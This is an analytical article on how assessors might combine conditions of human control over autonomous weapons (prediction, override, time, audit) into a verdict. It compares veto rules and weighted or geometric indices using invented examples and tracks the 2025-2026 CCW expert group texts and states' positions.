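# Veto or weighted score: how to combine the conditions of human control when assessing a weapon

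## What an assessment of human control has to decide

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has launched it or switched it on. Its sensors and software look for whatever matches a stored description of a target, such as a certain radar signal or the outline of a tank, and it attacks when it finds a match, without anyone approving the strike. The definition depends on what the weapon does, not on its appearance or technology. It excludes a drone whose remote pilot makes every targeting decision, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, and it includes some weapons that use no artificial intelligence.

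The person who activates such a weapon may not know which object it will hit, when or where. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. They cannot weigh the harm an attack will do to civilians without some idea of where it will happen. For this reason, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, has warned that autonomous weapons make it harder to comply with the rules protecting civilians. The UN human rights office has also raised the problem of who is accountable for what the weapon does.

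Human control is the ability of people to direct, limit and answer for a weapon's use of force. Diplomats call it "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The first phrase seems to go back to a 2013 policy paper on British unmanned systems, according to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), and within a year it had become a term of art at the UN. The second comes from UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where the group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) used it in a December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text*.

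Neither phrase settles how much control is enough. Total control cannot be the standard, since even an artillery officer does not know exactly where each shell will land. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a discussion paper by a British non-profit organisation, makes this point about uncertainty and describes control as the mechanism that carries human judgement into how a machine works. An assessor therefore has to ask whether control is sufficient, which no instrument can measure directly. Instead, the assessor judges several *conditions* in turn, such as whether people can predict the weapon's effects and whether someone can stop it.

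### Who assesses, and what they do with the verdict

Government weapon reviewers have the most formal role. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to determine whether the law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The review is supposed to continue from the first study of the weapon through development to adoption into service, and it may have to start again later. The non-profit Article 36, named after the provision, gives the example of an armed drone under a pilot's direct control. If engineers reconfigure the drone to take firing instructions from a separate computer, the whole system needs a new review. A software change alone can fundamentally alter human control.

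The boundary of the system under review can change. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, one component may find the target, another confirm it and a third fire, and they may swap roles from one engagement to the next. Aurel Sari concludes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the expert group's description of an autonomous weapon does not always make it possible to say in advance which combination of components qualifies.

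States disagree on whether these reviews already cover human control. Some hold that the existing legal framework suffices. Article 36, the organisation, replied that reviewers only measure weapons against existing law, and that they need an explicit duty of human control before they can evaluate it properly. Not every state has the same duty to review. According to a machine transcript from the United Nations, Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said in the expert group that each state would conduct reviews under its own obligations.

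Commanders make a narrower assessment, of a single mission. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* treats human control as a chain of decisions that runs from software developers through commanders to operators. It gives commanders more weight than the public debate usually does, because they can confine a weapon to a defined area, a limited time or certain kinds of military objective. People may have enough control over a weapon when it is used in an empty stretch of sea but too little when it is used in a town, so a commander can refuse to use a weapon that a reviewer has approved without contradicting the reviewer. Commanders also judge with incomplete knowledge, since no test programme covers everything an adversary might do.

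Academics and campaign organisations assess weapons from outside and cannot approve or ban them. Their verdicts are used in treaty talks, press reports and comparisons between systems. They also have less evidence, because public information, as A News notes, does not always establish how far a person took part in a given attack. But they can publish their scores and method in full, which a ministry handling secret data often cannot.

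These users need different things from a verdict. The reviewer needs a yes, a no, or a yes with restrictions. The commander needs to know whether to launch and, if not, what tighter limit would make a launch acceptable. A researcher comparing twenty systems may well prefer a number, but the reviewer cannot use a number until somebody has set the threshold for approval.

### Three ways from findings to a verdict

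A *combination rule* turns findings on several conditions into one verdict or number. The five conditions in the examples that follow come from an index published in 2026 that scores human control numerically. The assessor gives each of them a score from 0 to 1:

- Understand: people know how the weapon behaves before they use it.
- Predict: people can foresee which targets it will attack.
- Override: someone can stop it after activation.
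- Time: there is enough time to intervene.
- Audit: the weapon's actions leave a record that people can review.

Other lists are similar. Article 36 proposed four areas in 2017: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement with a chance to intervene; and accountability. The Lieber Institute's list, taken from the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report, adds the ability to restrict the weapon's area, duration and scale of use and to change its mission.

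One invented example is a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area until its sensors find a target and then dives into it. Its makers have tested it thoroughly, it attacks only one distinctive type of radar, it circles for up to an hour, and it transmits a log of everything it does. But it has no recall signal, so nobody can call it back after launch. An assessor scores it 0.9 on Understand, 0.8 on Predict, 0.1 on Override, 0.8 on Time and 0.9 on Audit.

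Under a *veto rule*, also called a conjunctive rule, a weapon that fails any one condition fails the assessment. The rule needs a floor, the lowest passing score on a single condition, here 0.5. The munition meets the floor on four conditions but falls below it on Override, so it fails, and more testing or better logs would not change that.

A *weighted index* works by addition. The assessor multiplies each condition's score by a weight, which expresses how much that condition counts, and adds the results. With five equal weights of 0.2, the munition's total is

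0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.70.

If the pass mark for the total is 0.60, the munition passes with 0.70. The weapon was the same in both calculations, and no score was in dispute. High marks for testing and record-keeping made up for the missing recall signal. Someone who saw only the total would not learn that the signal was missing.

The veto rule is not always the stricter of the two. One example is a second invented weapon, a gun turret that guards a base and fires on approaching vehicles. Its operator has a working stop button, but the vehicles come fast, and the turret is mediocre on every other condition.

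| | Loitering munition | Gun turret |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Predict | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Override | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Time | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Audit | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total (equal weights) | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Veto rule, floor 0.5 | fails | passes |
| Weighted index, pass mark 0.60 | passes | fails |

Each weapon passes under one rule and fails under the other. Different pass marks would change these results. With a total pass mark of 0.55, for example, both weapons would pass the index. The rules would still differ, because strengths can make up for weaknesses under the index but not under the veto.

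Which verdict on the munition is right depends on whether a weapon needs a recall signal. Munitions that choose their own targets generally cannot return after launch, but the Lieber Institute observes that accountability for them is still relatively easy to establish, because a person controls the activation. If that is enough, the veto rule has produced a false fail by rejecting a weapon that meets every necessary condition. But an hour is long enough for a radar crew to park beside a hospital, and the log would record the strike accurately without preventing it. If Override is necessary, the index has produced a false pass.

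The munition's score for Time is also questionable. It added 0.16 to the total, although an hour in which to intervene is of very little use to people who have no means of intervening. In a plain weighted sum, each condition's score adds the same amount whatever the other scores are. The turret has a milder version of this problem. According to Just Security, too much trust in the machine, fatigue from long watches, overload, and systems that act faster than people can follow all undermine operators in practice. Under such pressure an override can become more symbolic than real, so an assessor who scored the turret's stop button without watching anyone use it may have scored it too high.

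In the third practice, the assessor considers all the conditions together and gives an overall judgement, with no stated rule for reaching it. Article 36's 2017 paper comes close to this. It gives reviewers a long set of questions but explicitly draws no clear line between sufficient and insufficient control, because the tests interact. A weapon with a broad target description may need to be limited to a smaller area and a shorter running time than a weapon with a narrow one. The United States has taken a related position, denying that any "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" applies to every context.

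Overall judgement works for such trade-offs, which a fixed floor or fixed weights handle badly, but the judgement is very hard to check. One reviewer could treat the missing recall signal as decisive and another could treat it as tolerable, and neither would have to write down why.

### Where the UN talks stand

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the obvious place to look for an agreed rule, has no protocol on autonomous weapons, although existing international humanitarian law applies to them. States adopted the convention in 1980 to prohibit or restrict conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. It has 128 states parties, and its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others.

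The expert group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* gives the date as 5 September because delegates stopped the clock that evening and talked into the night. The report sets out elements for a possible instrument, which the group's chair summarised at a preparatory meeting for the review conference, according to a machine transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. They include a characterisation of the weapons, a requirement of control and human judgement with some detail on how people exercise it, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility and accountability.

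In August the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the draft's requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed the references to all four, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text.

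The convention's review conference followed on 16 to 20 November 2026, running over into the early hours of 21 November. It gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, which A News reports could still mean a binding protocol. Some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, and the conference settled on "develop". The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, though a majority of the convention's parties, 70 states by Human Rights Watch's count, had supported moving to negotiations on them.

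Neither the chair's summary nor the account by Human Rights Watch mentions a veto, weighting or pass mark for combining the conditions. States have agreed that people must exercise control and judgement, and have described some ways of doing so, but assessors apparently still have to decide for themselves how to judge a weapon that does well on some conditions and badly on others.

Some governments would like to keep it that way. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should decide on the specific forms and methods of control, and Turkey stated in the expert group its understanding that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard. On either view, two states could give the munition identical scores, then one could approve it and the other refuse it, and both could say they had kept to everything agreed in Geneva.

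## Deciding which conditions are necessary

The assessor has to work out which conditions are necessary before choosing between the veto rule and the weighted index. A veto rule enforces every condition on the assessor's list, even trivial ones, and an index adds up whatever scores it receives, so neither can settle whether the loitering munition needs a recall signal.

### A test for necessity

A condition is necessary if people could no longer direct, limit or answer for a weapon's use of force when that condition was completely absent and every other condition on the list was fully met. If they still could, the condition is useful but not necessary.

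The other conditions have to be perfect so that they have the best chance of compensating for the missing one. The test assumes that raising a score never reduces control. If people lack control at (1, 1, 0, 1, 1), they then also lack it at every other combination with a 0 in third place, since the remaining scores can't be higher, so one imagined case is enough. A radio link that lets people abort an attack also gives an enemy something to jam or hijack, but this doesn't contradict the assumption, because that danger belongs in the score for Predict, which the test keeps at 1.

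The "predict" condition is clearly necessary. If people cannot foresee what the weapon will attack, even a few seconds ahead, they do not know when to press stop, although they may know its general behaviour, have a working stop control and plenty of time, and receive a full log afterwards.

Override, by contrast, is not necessary for every weapon in every use. Suppose a missile flies for twenty seconds across empty sea towards a warship, and nobody can recall it. The person who launched it knew what it would hit and can answer for that. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either.

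This does not excuse the munition's lack of a recall signal, because the munition circles for an hour and the person launching it cannot foresee conditions for that long. Its 0.8 for Predict came from tests of which radar it attacks, and those tests could not show who would be standing near the radar forty minutes after launch. An assessor who scored Predict for the whole hour might keep the 0.8 over an empty desert but would have to cut it sharply over a town.

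Time is of little use without Override, as the munition showed, and the reverse is also true, so it makes sense to treat them as one condition, a usable chance to intervene. Some existing weapons don't meet this condition. According to a machine transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore objected in the expert group's final session to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. It described air defences facing threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully.

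Whether audit is a necessary condition depends on what the assessor counts as audit. Human control includes accountability for the use of force, so people lose some control if investigators cannot trace a strike to someone's decision. A log made by the weapon is one way to trace it, but launch orders, radio recordings and witnesses may also be enough.

The test does not work for Understand because it imagines a weapon that scores perfectly on Predict and zero on Understand. No such weapon could exist, since nobody can fully predict a weapon whose behaviour they do not know. When the test fails in this way, the two conditions are linked, and adding their scores causes a problem, which a later list in this section illustrates.

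The answers above changed between sea, desert and town, so an assessor should run the test on a described use of the weapon. A weapon with two very different uses may need two lists. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research has compiled scenarios that can serve as these descriptions. They cover autonomous weapons in land, sea and air operations, with legal questions for each, and the institute ran workshops on them during the expert group's final session, according to the meeting page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

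The test is also limited because it treats a condition as wholly present or wholly absent, while real weapons fall in between. Assessors have to deal with those partial cases when they set the pass marks.

### Conditions and measures

The recall signal and the log are both *measures*, concrete means of meeting a condition. To tell a measure from a condition, an assessor can ask what the item is for. A recall signal is meant to keep the weapon's effects within what the commander intended, and so is a timer that deactivates the weapon or a boundary of coordinates that it cannot cross. Limiting the effects is a condition, because it is part of control itself rather than a way to achieve another item on the list.

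Two delegations made a similar distinction in the expert group. The United Kingdom held that people exercise legal judgement about an attack's expected effects, then implement that judgement through control measures, some applied to the weapon and some to how and where forces use it. The ICRC stated that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly.

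A weapon meets a condition if at least one adequate measure or set of measures secures it, and it passes only if it meets every necessary condition. An assessor who puts the recall signal on a veto list will therefore wrongly reject a short-range missile that meets the same condition with a reliable timer. The error comes from listing a measure instead of a condition, so it would occur wherever the floor is set.

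Accepting either of two measures requires care, because they rarely protect against exactly the same things. A timer still works when the enemy jams the radio, but it would not stop the munition from diving at a radar beside a hospital before the time runs out. An operator who is watching could recall the munition, provided that the link works. If the flight lasts only two minutes, the difference between the measures nearly disappears, because little can change in that time. Before accepting one measure in place of another, the assessor should list the ways people could lose control in this use (jamming, civilians arriving, a mistaken identification) and check that the substitute covers the ones that matter.

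A measure can also serve several conditions. Realistic testing helps people understand a weapon and predict its effects, so leaving it out weakens both.

### Three published lists

Researchers have proposed many lists of what human control consists of, and most mix conditions with measures. Three of the lists combine their items in usefully different ways.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, named three essential components:

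- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers and testers have prepared the weapon, and trainers the operators, so that operators control its use effectively.

Calling a component "essential" implies a veto, since an operator cannot do without it. But the paper gives no rule for a component that is only partly present. Assessors have to judge those cases by words such as "informed" and "enough", which they will interpret differently.

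The decision is clearly necessary. An operator who fires out of habit, without deciding anything, is not in control, even with excellent information and a thoroughly tested weapon. The information component is harder to remove on its own, because without adequate information the decision is no longer informed. Design, testing and training are measures that matter for what they let the operator know and do, and extra training can sometimes make up for an awkward design. A veto on all three components would be reasonable if, for the third, the assessor asked only whether the operator's control is effective, not how the armed forces achieved it.

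Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) starts from three functions that human control is supposed to serve. The person acts as a fail-safe, helping to prevent a malfunction from turning into an unlawful attack. The person can also be held responsible under criminal law. Finally, the person acts as a moral agent, so that no machine makes decisions about people's lives, bodies and property.

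The framework requires all three functions for every weapon, so the absence of any one is a veto. How closely a person must be involved can vary. The framework uses a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey that runs from a person deliberating over every target, through a person approving the machine's choice or having a short time to veto it, to no human involvement. Because people are uncertain how autonomous weapons will behave, the stricter levels apply by default. States can relax them only by an international agreement that lists the exceptions, and only where the looser level still preserves all three functions.

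When an assessor cannot tell whether humans would keep control without a condition, a default to the stricter level treats the condition as necessary until someone shows otherwise. Some weapons will therefore fail when they should pass. Singapore's air defences, for example, would fail until states agreed on an exception, and the expert group has found it very hard to agree on much less.

Moral agency is the most disputed of the functions. Suppose people can stop any malfunction and a commander answers for every strike, but the machine alone picks which soldiers die. An assessor who thinks a machine's decision to kill violates the victim's dignity will conclude that human control has been lost, while one who asks only whether the attack complied with IHL may conclude that nothing is missing. Both can apply the test correctly. They disagree about what control is for, so an assessor has to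 state that purpose before starting.

Jonathan Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, uses five facets: awareness, weaponeering (choosing a weapon and its settings to suit the target), control of the context in which the weapon operates, prediction and accountability. Kwik treats awareness as a basis for control of the context, prediction and accountability, because a commander who knows little about the weapon and the surroundings cannot choose a suitable area for it, foresee its effects or fairly be blamed for them. The framework gives no formula for combining the five facets into one score.

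The necessity test therefore can't be applied to awareness, just as it couldn't be applied to Understand. Removing awareness also removes much of three other facets, so no weapon could lack it and be perfect on the rest. Awareness is certainly necessary, but adding up the facet scores would count it more than once.

Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor gives each of the five facets a weight of 0.2, and that awareness determines half of each score for context control, prediction and accountability. Awareness then contributes 0.2 directly and another 0.1 through each of those three facets, so its real weight is 0.5, two and a half times what the assessor chose. If the awareness score falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the total drops by 0.20 instead of 0.08. A good awareness score also raises the total by two and a half times as much as the assessor intended.

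The assessor can correct for this in two ways. One is to leave awareness out of the sum and let it count through the facets that depend on it. The other is to score those facets only for what awareness does not already explain, which is hard to do in practice. Linked facets cause a milder problem under a veto rule. The verdict stays the same, because one failure is enough, but a single cause can produce four recorded failures and make the weapon look worse than another with one equally disqualifying defect.

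### The logical form of the UN text

The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) combined its items in several ways within two pages, and the differences depended mostly on small words.

Its prohibitions are vetoes. States may not use an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". The natural reading is that people must be able to do both, so a weapon that fails either condition is banned. The wording could also be read as banning only weapons that fail both, but that would fit poorly with existing law, which already forbids weapons whose effects attackers cannot limit, however well they foresee them. A germ that will certainly spread is the standard example. Anticipating effects and limiting them are therefore two necessary conditions.

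The draft's list of measures, by contrast, provided that states "should" ensure human judgement and control in five ways: a responsible chain of command, limits on the scale of the operation, a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters, a way to deactivate it, and confinement to a defined area and to military objects. The draft did not join the five with "and" or "or". The list opened with "inter alia" (among other things), so a weapon with all five could still lack adequate control. Missing one did not prove a breach, since states only "should" adopt them.

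Under the draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The loitering munition has no recall signal, but it would satisfy this condition if it destroyed itself at the end of its hour. It might still fall under the prohibition if nobody could anticipate its effects during that hour.

States rewrote much of this before adopting the final report, which UNODA lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. An assessor should take the current wording from that document, and should not quote the December draft as the agreed text. The chair's presentation of the report, Turkey's closing statement and the account by Human Rights Watch establish these changes:

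| | December 2025 draft | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the requirement | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "control and human judgment" |
| Law that control must serve | international law, in particular IHL | narrower: IHL only, by Human Rights Watch's account |
| Ethical considerations | the chain of command should give them due regard | removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | not mentioned; in the text by July 2026 | removed |
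| Understanding the weapon | people should understand its capabilities, limits and effects | its use and effects must be such that people can understand them |

The new name is relevant to which conditions are necessary. Israel had objected that treating "human judgment and control" as a single concept encourages readers to expect continuous control while the weapon operates. It argued that people can also exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate. On that view, Override cannot be a condition for every weapon, which is also the result of the necessity test.

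The ban on effects that people cannot anticipate and limit probably remained in the text. It was in paragraph 32 of the July draft, and the ICRC urged states to keep it. Human Rights Watch does not list it among the deletions, and Turkey's closing statement listed paragraph 32 among those that still used "must". Other duties were dropped. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph that, as Austria noted, dealt with manufacturing. According to that day's transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and that "should" risked weakening existing duties.

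The measures caused the sharpest disagreement about how the conditions should combine. In the final week, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked delegates to retain two of them: an assurance that only a human can change the weapon's target and mission parameters, and an ability to deactivate or neutralise it. According to the United Nations transcript, Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "inter alia" and "can limit" would turn essential safeguards into options. The ICRC insisted that every autonomous weapon required all the listed measures and that only the details could vary. Canada answered that the measures were neither existing nor cumulative obligations, and that states should choose measures to fit the context.

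The ICRC's position leaves some flexibility. It pointed out that the measures contained no thresholds, such as a maximum area or duration, and that some required only that a user *can* do something, such as limit the weapon's operation, without always having to do it. The measures can therefore be read as conditions that every weapon must meet in some form. Canada treated them as a list to choose from. An assessor who follows the ICRC can reject a weapon that fails any item, while one who follows Canada must first decide which items the particular use needs.

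The adopted report does not seem to have settled which measures are necessary. The chair's summary mentioned only "relevant measures" and left open whether states need all of them, and Reuters reports that the text is non-binding. At least one measure also remained disputed. Turkey stated in the closing United Nations transcript that paragraph 36(d) does not preclude autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person authorised earlier.

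### How humanitarian law combines its duties

Nearly all these texts refer to IHL as the standard, and it contains both a veto and a weighing. Its duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution are cumulative, so meeting one does not make up for breaching another. An attack on a genuine tank is unlawful if the expected civilian deaths are excessive, and a modest expected death toll does not excuse an attacker who could easily have waited for the street to empty. The attacker remains bound by these duties even if the enemy violates the law, as Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I explicitly states.

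Article 51(4) also sets necessary conditions, but it states them as violations. It lists three kinds of indiscriminate attack: those that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective, those using a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at one, and those using a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. Because the list is joined by "or", any one of the three makes an attack indiscriminate.

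The rule on proportionality, however, does require weighing. The attacker compares the expected harm to civilians with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated, and the attack is unlawful if the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage. A greater advantage can justify more harm, and the treaty sets no ratio. Precautions also involve some weighing, since the usual definition of "feasible" includes both humanitarian and military considerations. But only certain factors can be weighed. A large military advantage never permits an attack on civilians as such, and excellent record-keeping does not make excessive harm proportionate.

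The law lets strengths offset weaknesses within some duties, but not between duties. A weighted index would therefore contradict the law if it let a good record on precautions offset a failure of distinction.

The legal duties bind the people who plan and carry out attacks, and a condition of control matters in law only insofar as those people need it to fulfil a duty. A condition can therefore be unnecessary even though the duties are necessary. Under a legal version of the necessity test, a condition is necessary if an attacker could not comply with every duty using a weapon that meets all the other conditions but not this one. Predict is necessary because nobody can compare the expected harm with the advantage without foreseeing the weapon's effects. Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm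 would be excessive. The ICRC's study of customary law describes this as a duty to do "everything feasible". An attacker who cannot recall the weapon might not breach this duty during the flight, but may already have breached the duty to choose suitable weapons by launching it where conditions could change.

### Whose list it is

Russia wants to leave the forms of control to each state, though it accepts that human control is an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL. Turkey holds that the Geneva text sets no new standard and that the paragraphs using "must" bind each state only as far as its existing obligations do. Both positions count against a list of necessary conditions fixed by outsiders. Austria told the preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that it feared "a myriad of national approaches" that would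 undermine the law. A binding list looks distant in any case, because the convention works by consensus and any one country can block an agreement, as the Associated Press explains in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

These positions weaken the case for a list of required measures more than the case for a list of required conditions. If Russia may choose its own methods, an assessor cannot fail a Russian weapon merely because it has no recall signal, or treat the missing signal as a breach of something states agreed. But Russia has affirmed that IHL applies fully to these weapons, and its commanders could not comply with IHL unless they could anticipate and limit a weapon's effects. Russia therefore cannot easily deny that this ability is necessary, and its freedom to choose methods covers only those that provide it.

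Turkey is a harder case, because it has not joined Additional Protocol I and has stated that accepting the expert group's wording does not mean accepting it as customary law. The ICRC's customary law study treats distinction, proportionality and precautions as binding on every state. Conditions that rest on those principles should therefore still apply to Turkey, though conditions that rest on the detail of a particular article may not apply.

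The assessor should record the ground for each condition: a treaty rule that binds the state in question, a customary rule, the non-binding text of 2026, or an ethical argument such as the one about moral agency. If a weapon fails only on the ethical ground, the report can give that finding separately. With the grounds recorded, a ministry that rejects the ethical argument would still see which of its legal duties its commanders would breach by launching the munition over a town.

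## Choosing how conditions combine

Once the list is settled, the assessor needs a rule for combining the findings, and a few formulas cover the main choices. In all of them, the list has n conditions, and the weapon's scores on them are s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 1. The floors are f₁ to fₙ, and the weights are w₁ to wₙ, which are nonnegative and add up to 1.

### The main rules

The veto rule passes a weapon if

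s₁ ≥ f₁ and s₂ ≥ f₂ and … and sₙ ≥ fₙ.

A veto rule doesn't need precise scores. The assessor only has to say whether the weapon meets the minimum for each condition, so "adequate" and "inadequate" work as well as decimals. But the rule assumes that every condition on the list is necessary and that someone can say where "adequate" begins.

A rule similar to the veto uses only the lowest score, min(s₁, …, sₙ). If every floor is 0.5, requiring a lowest score of at least 0.5 gives the same verdicts as the veto. The assessor can also use the lowest score to rank weapons, but then the conditions must be scored on comparable scales. If a 0.4 on Audit is not as bad as a 0.4 on Override, the lowest score may not identify the worst defect.

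A counting rule passes a weapon that reaches the floor on at least k of the n conditions. Economists use a similar rule to decide who is poor. Alkire and Foster (2008), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, set one cutoff within each dimension, to decide whether a person is deprived in it, and another for how many deprivations make a person poor. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* describes the extremes of the second cutoff. If it is very low, one deprivation is enough, which economists call the union approach, and if it is very high, only people deprived in every dimension are poor, which is the intersection approach.

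For weapons, the union approach is the veto rule, because a single failure is enough to reject a weapon. The intersection approach would reject only a weapon that failed every condition. An assessor could choose a rule in between and reject weapons with two or more failures. The loitering munition fails only on Override, so it would pass under that rule.

Counting makes sense for poverty because a person who lacks one thing may be managing fairly well. It makes less sense for necessary conditions, since by definition people lose control if any one is absent. But it suits the measures used to meet a condition, since one adequate measure is enough.

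Counting also ignores how far a score falls below the floor, so 0.49 counts the same as 0. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) gives a similar example from country rankings. If the threshold is 20% above the average, countries 25% and 30% above the average count equally.

The weighted arithmetic mean is the weighted index that gave the munition 0.70:

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

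The weighted score assumes that equal steps on a scale add equal amounts of control, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 on Override adds as much as going from 0.8 to 0.9. The veto and the counting rule don't require this assumption.

The weighted geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them, with the weights as powers:

s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ.

A geometric mean of the scores is 0 if any score is 0. Because it depends on ratios, each scale must have a true zero, and a score of 0.2 must mean twice as much of the condition as 0.1. The UN's Human Development Index has used a geometric mean since 2010.

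### One family of rules

The two means and the lowest score all belong to one family, the power mean:

M(p) = (w₁s₁^p + w₂s₂^p + … + wₙsₙ^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, and the weights stop mattering as long as none of them is 0.

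Two invented weapons illustrate the effect of the exponent. Weapon A scores 0.8 on all five conditions, while weapon B scores 1 on four and 0.1 on the fifth. The table uses equal weights and also includes the munition and the gun turret.

| Rule | p | Weapon A | Weapon B | Munition | Turret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
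| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Lowest score | −∞ | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

B scores slightly higher than A, but only under the arithmetic mean. The two weapons tie when p is about 0.84, so a small move away from that mean reverses their order. The turret also overtakes the munition under the geometric mean.

*Compensability* is the degree to which a high score on one condition can make up for a low score on another. In this family it has an exact value. If a weapon loses a very small amount on condition i, the gain on condition j that restores the total is the loss multiplied by

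(wᵢ / wⱼ) × (sⱼ / sᵢ)^(1 − p).

The munition scores 0.1 on Override and 0.9 on Audit. If its Override score falls slightly, then with equal weights, an equal gain on Audit offsets the loss under the arithmetic mean. The gain must be 9 times as large as the loss under the geometric mean and 81 times as large under the harmonic mean. If the munition is rated by its lowest score, no gain on Audit is enough.

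The OECD handbook recommends the geometric mean as a compromise between letting high scores fully offset low ones and allowing no offset at all, partly because it rewards improving low scores more than high ones. Raising the munition's Override from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.02 to the arithmetic mean, and so does raising Understand from 0.9 to 1. Under the geometric mean, the change to Override adds 0.08 and the change to Understand only 0.01, so the makers would gain most by improving the recall signal.

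But the geometric mean guarantees rejection only when a condition scores exactly 0, so it is weaker than a veto. With Override at 0.2, which might mean a recall signal that works only for the first few minutes of an hour-long flight, the munition's geometric mean is 0.64, which clears a pass mark of 0.60. The geometric mean is also sensitive to differences between very low scores, which are hard to tell apart. If one assessor gave weapon B 0.05 on its weak condition and another gave it 0.01, its geometric mean would be 0.55 with the first score and 0.40 with the second, while its arithmetic mean would hardly change.

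No exponent solves the problem of Time and Override. The exchange formula contains only the scores of the two conditions being exchanged, so the rate between Time and Audit is the same whether or not the weapon has a stop control. A sensible assessor might accept less record-keeping in exchange for another ten minutes in which to intervene, but not if nobody could intervene anyway. The conditions therefore lack what the OECD handbook calls preference independence, meaning that the trade-off between two items does not depend on the others. The handbook explains that an additive index is valid only if its items have this property, and Munda (2012), in *Beyond GDP*, observes that index makers rarely test for it. Merging Time and Override into one condition before adding the scores removes the dependence.

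### What a weight means in a sum

The five conditions come from an index for cyber weapons in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026). The index gives Override a weight of 0.30, Understand and Predict 0.25 each, and Time and Audit 0.10 each. The paper justifies Override's large weight on the grounds that the EU's AI Act and ICRC guidance both treat the ability to abort in real time as a main dividing line between acceptable and unacceptable autonomy.

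In a weighted sum, though, a weight can only be a rate of exchange between conditions, not a measure of importance, as Munda and Nardo (2005) proved in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*. If a weapon loses 0.10 on Override, its total falls by 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03. A gain of 0.12 on Predict adds 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.03 and fully offsets the loss, as does a gain of 0.30 on Audit. A higher weight on Override means that larger gains are needed to offset the same loss, but at any weight below 1, gains on other conditions can still offset some loss on Override.

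The rate also depends on the scales the assessor chooses. In an example from Munda and Nardo, one percentage point fewer protected species is worth 100 million euros of extra GDP. If statisticians switch to GDP per person, the same trade-off might be 100 euros a head, and the weight on GDP has to rise enormously to preserve it. Something similar could happen with Time. If the score rises evenly from 0 for no warning to 1 for ten minutes, a weight of 0.10 makes each minute worth 0.01. If another assessor's scale reaches 1 at five minutes, each of those minutes is worth 0.02 unless the weight is halved.

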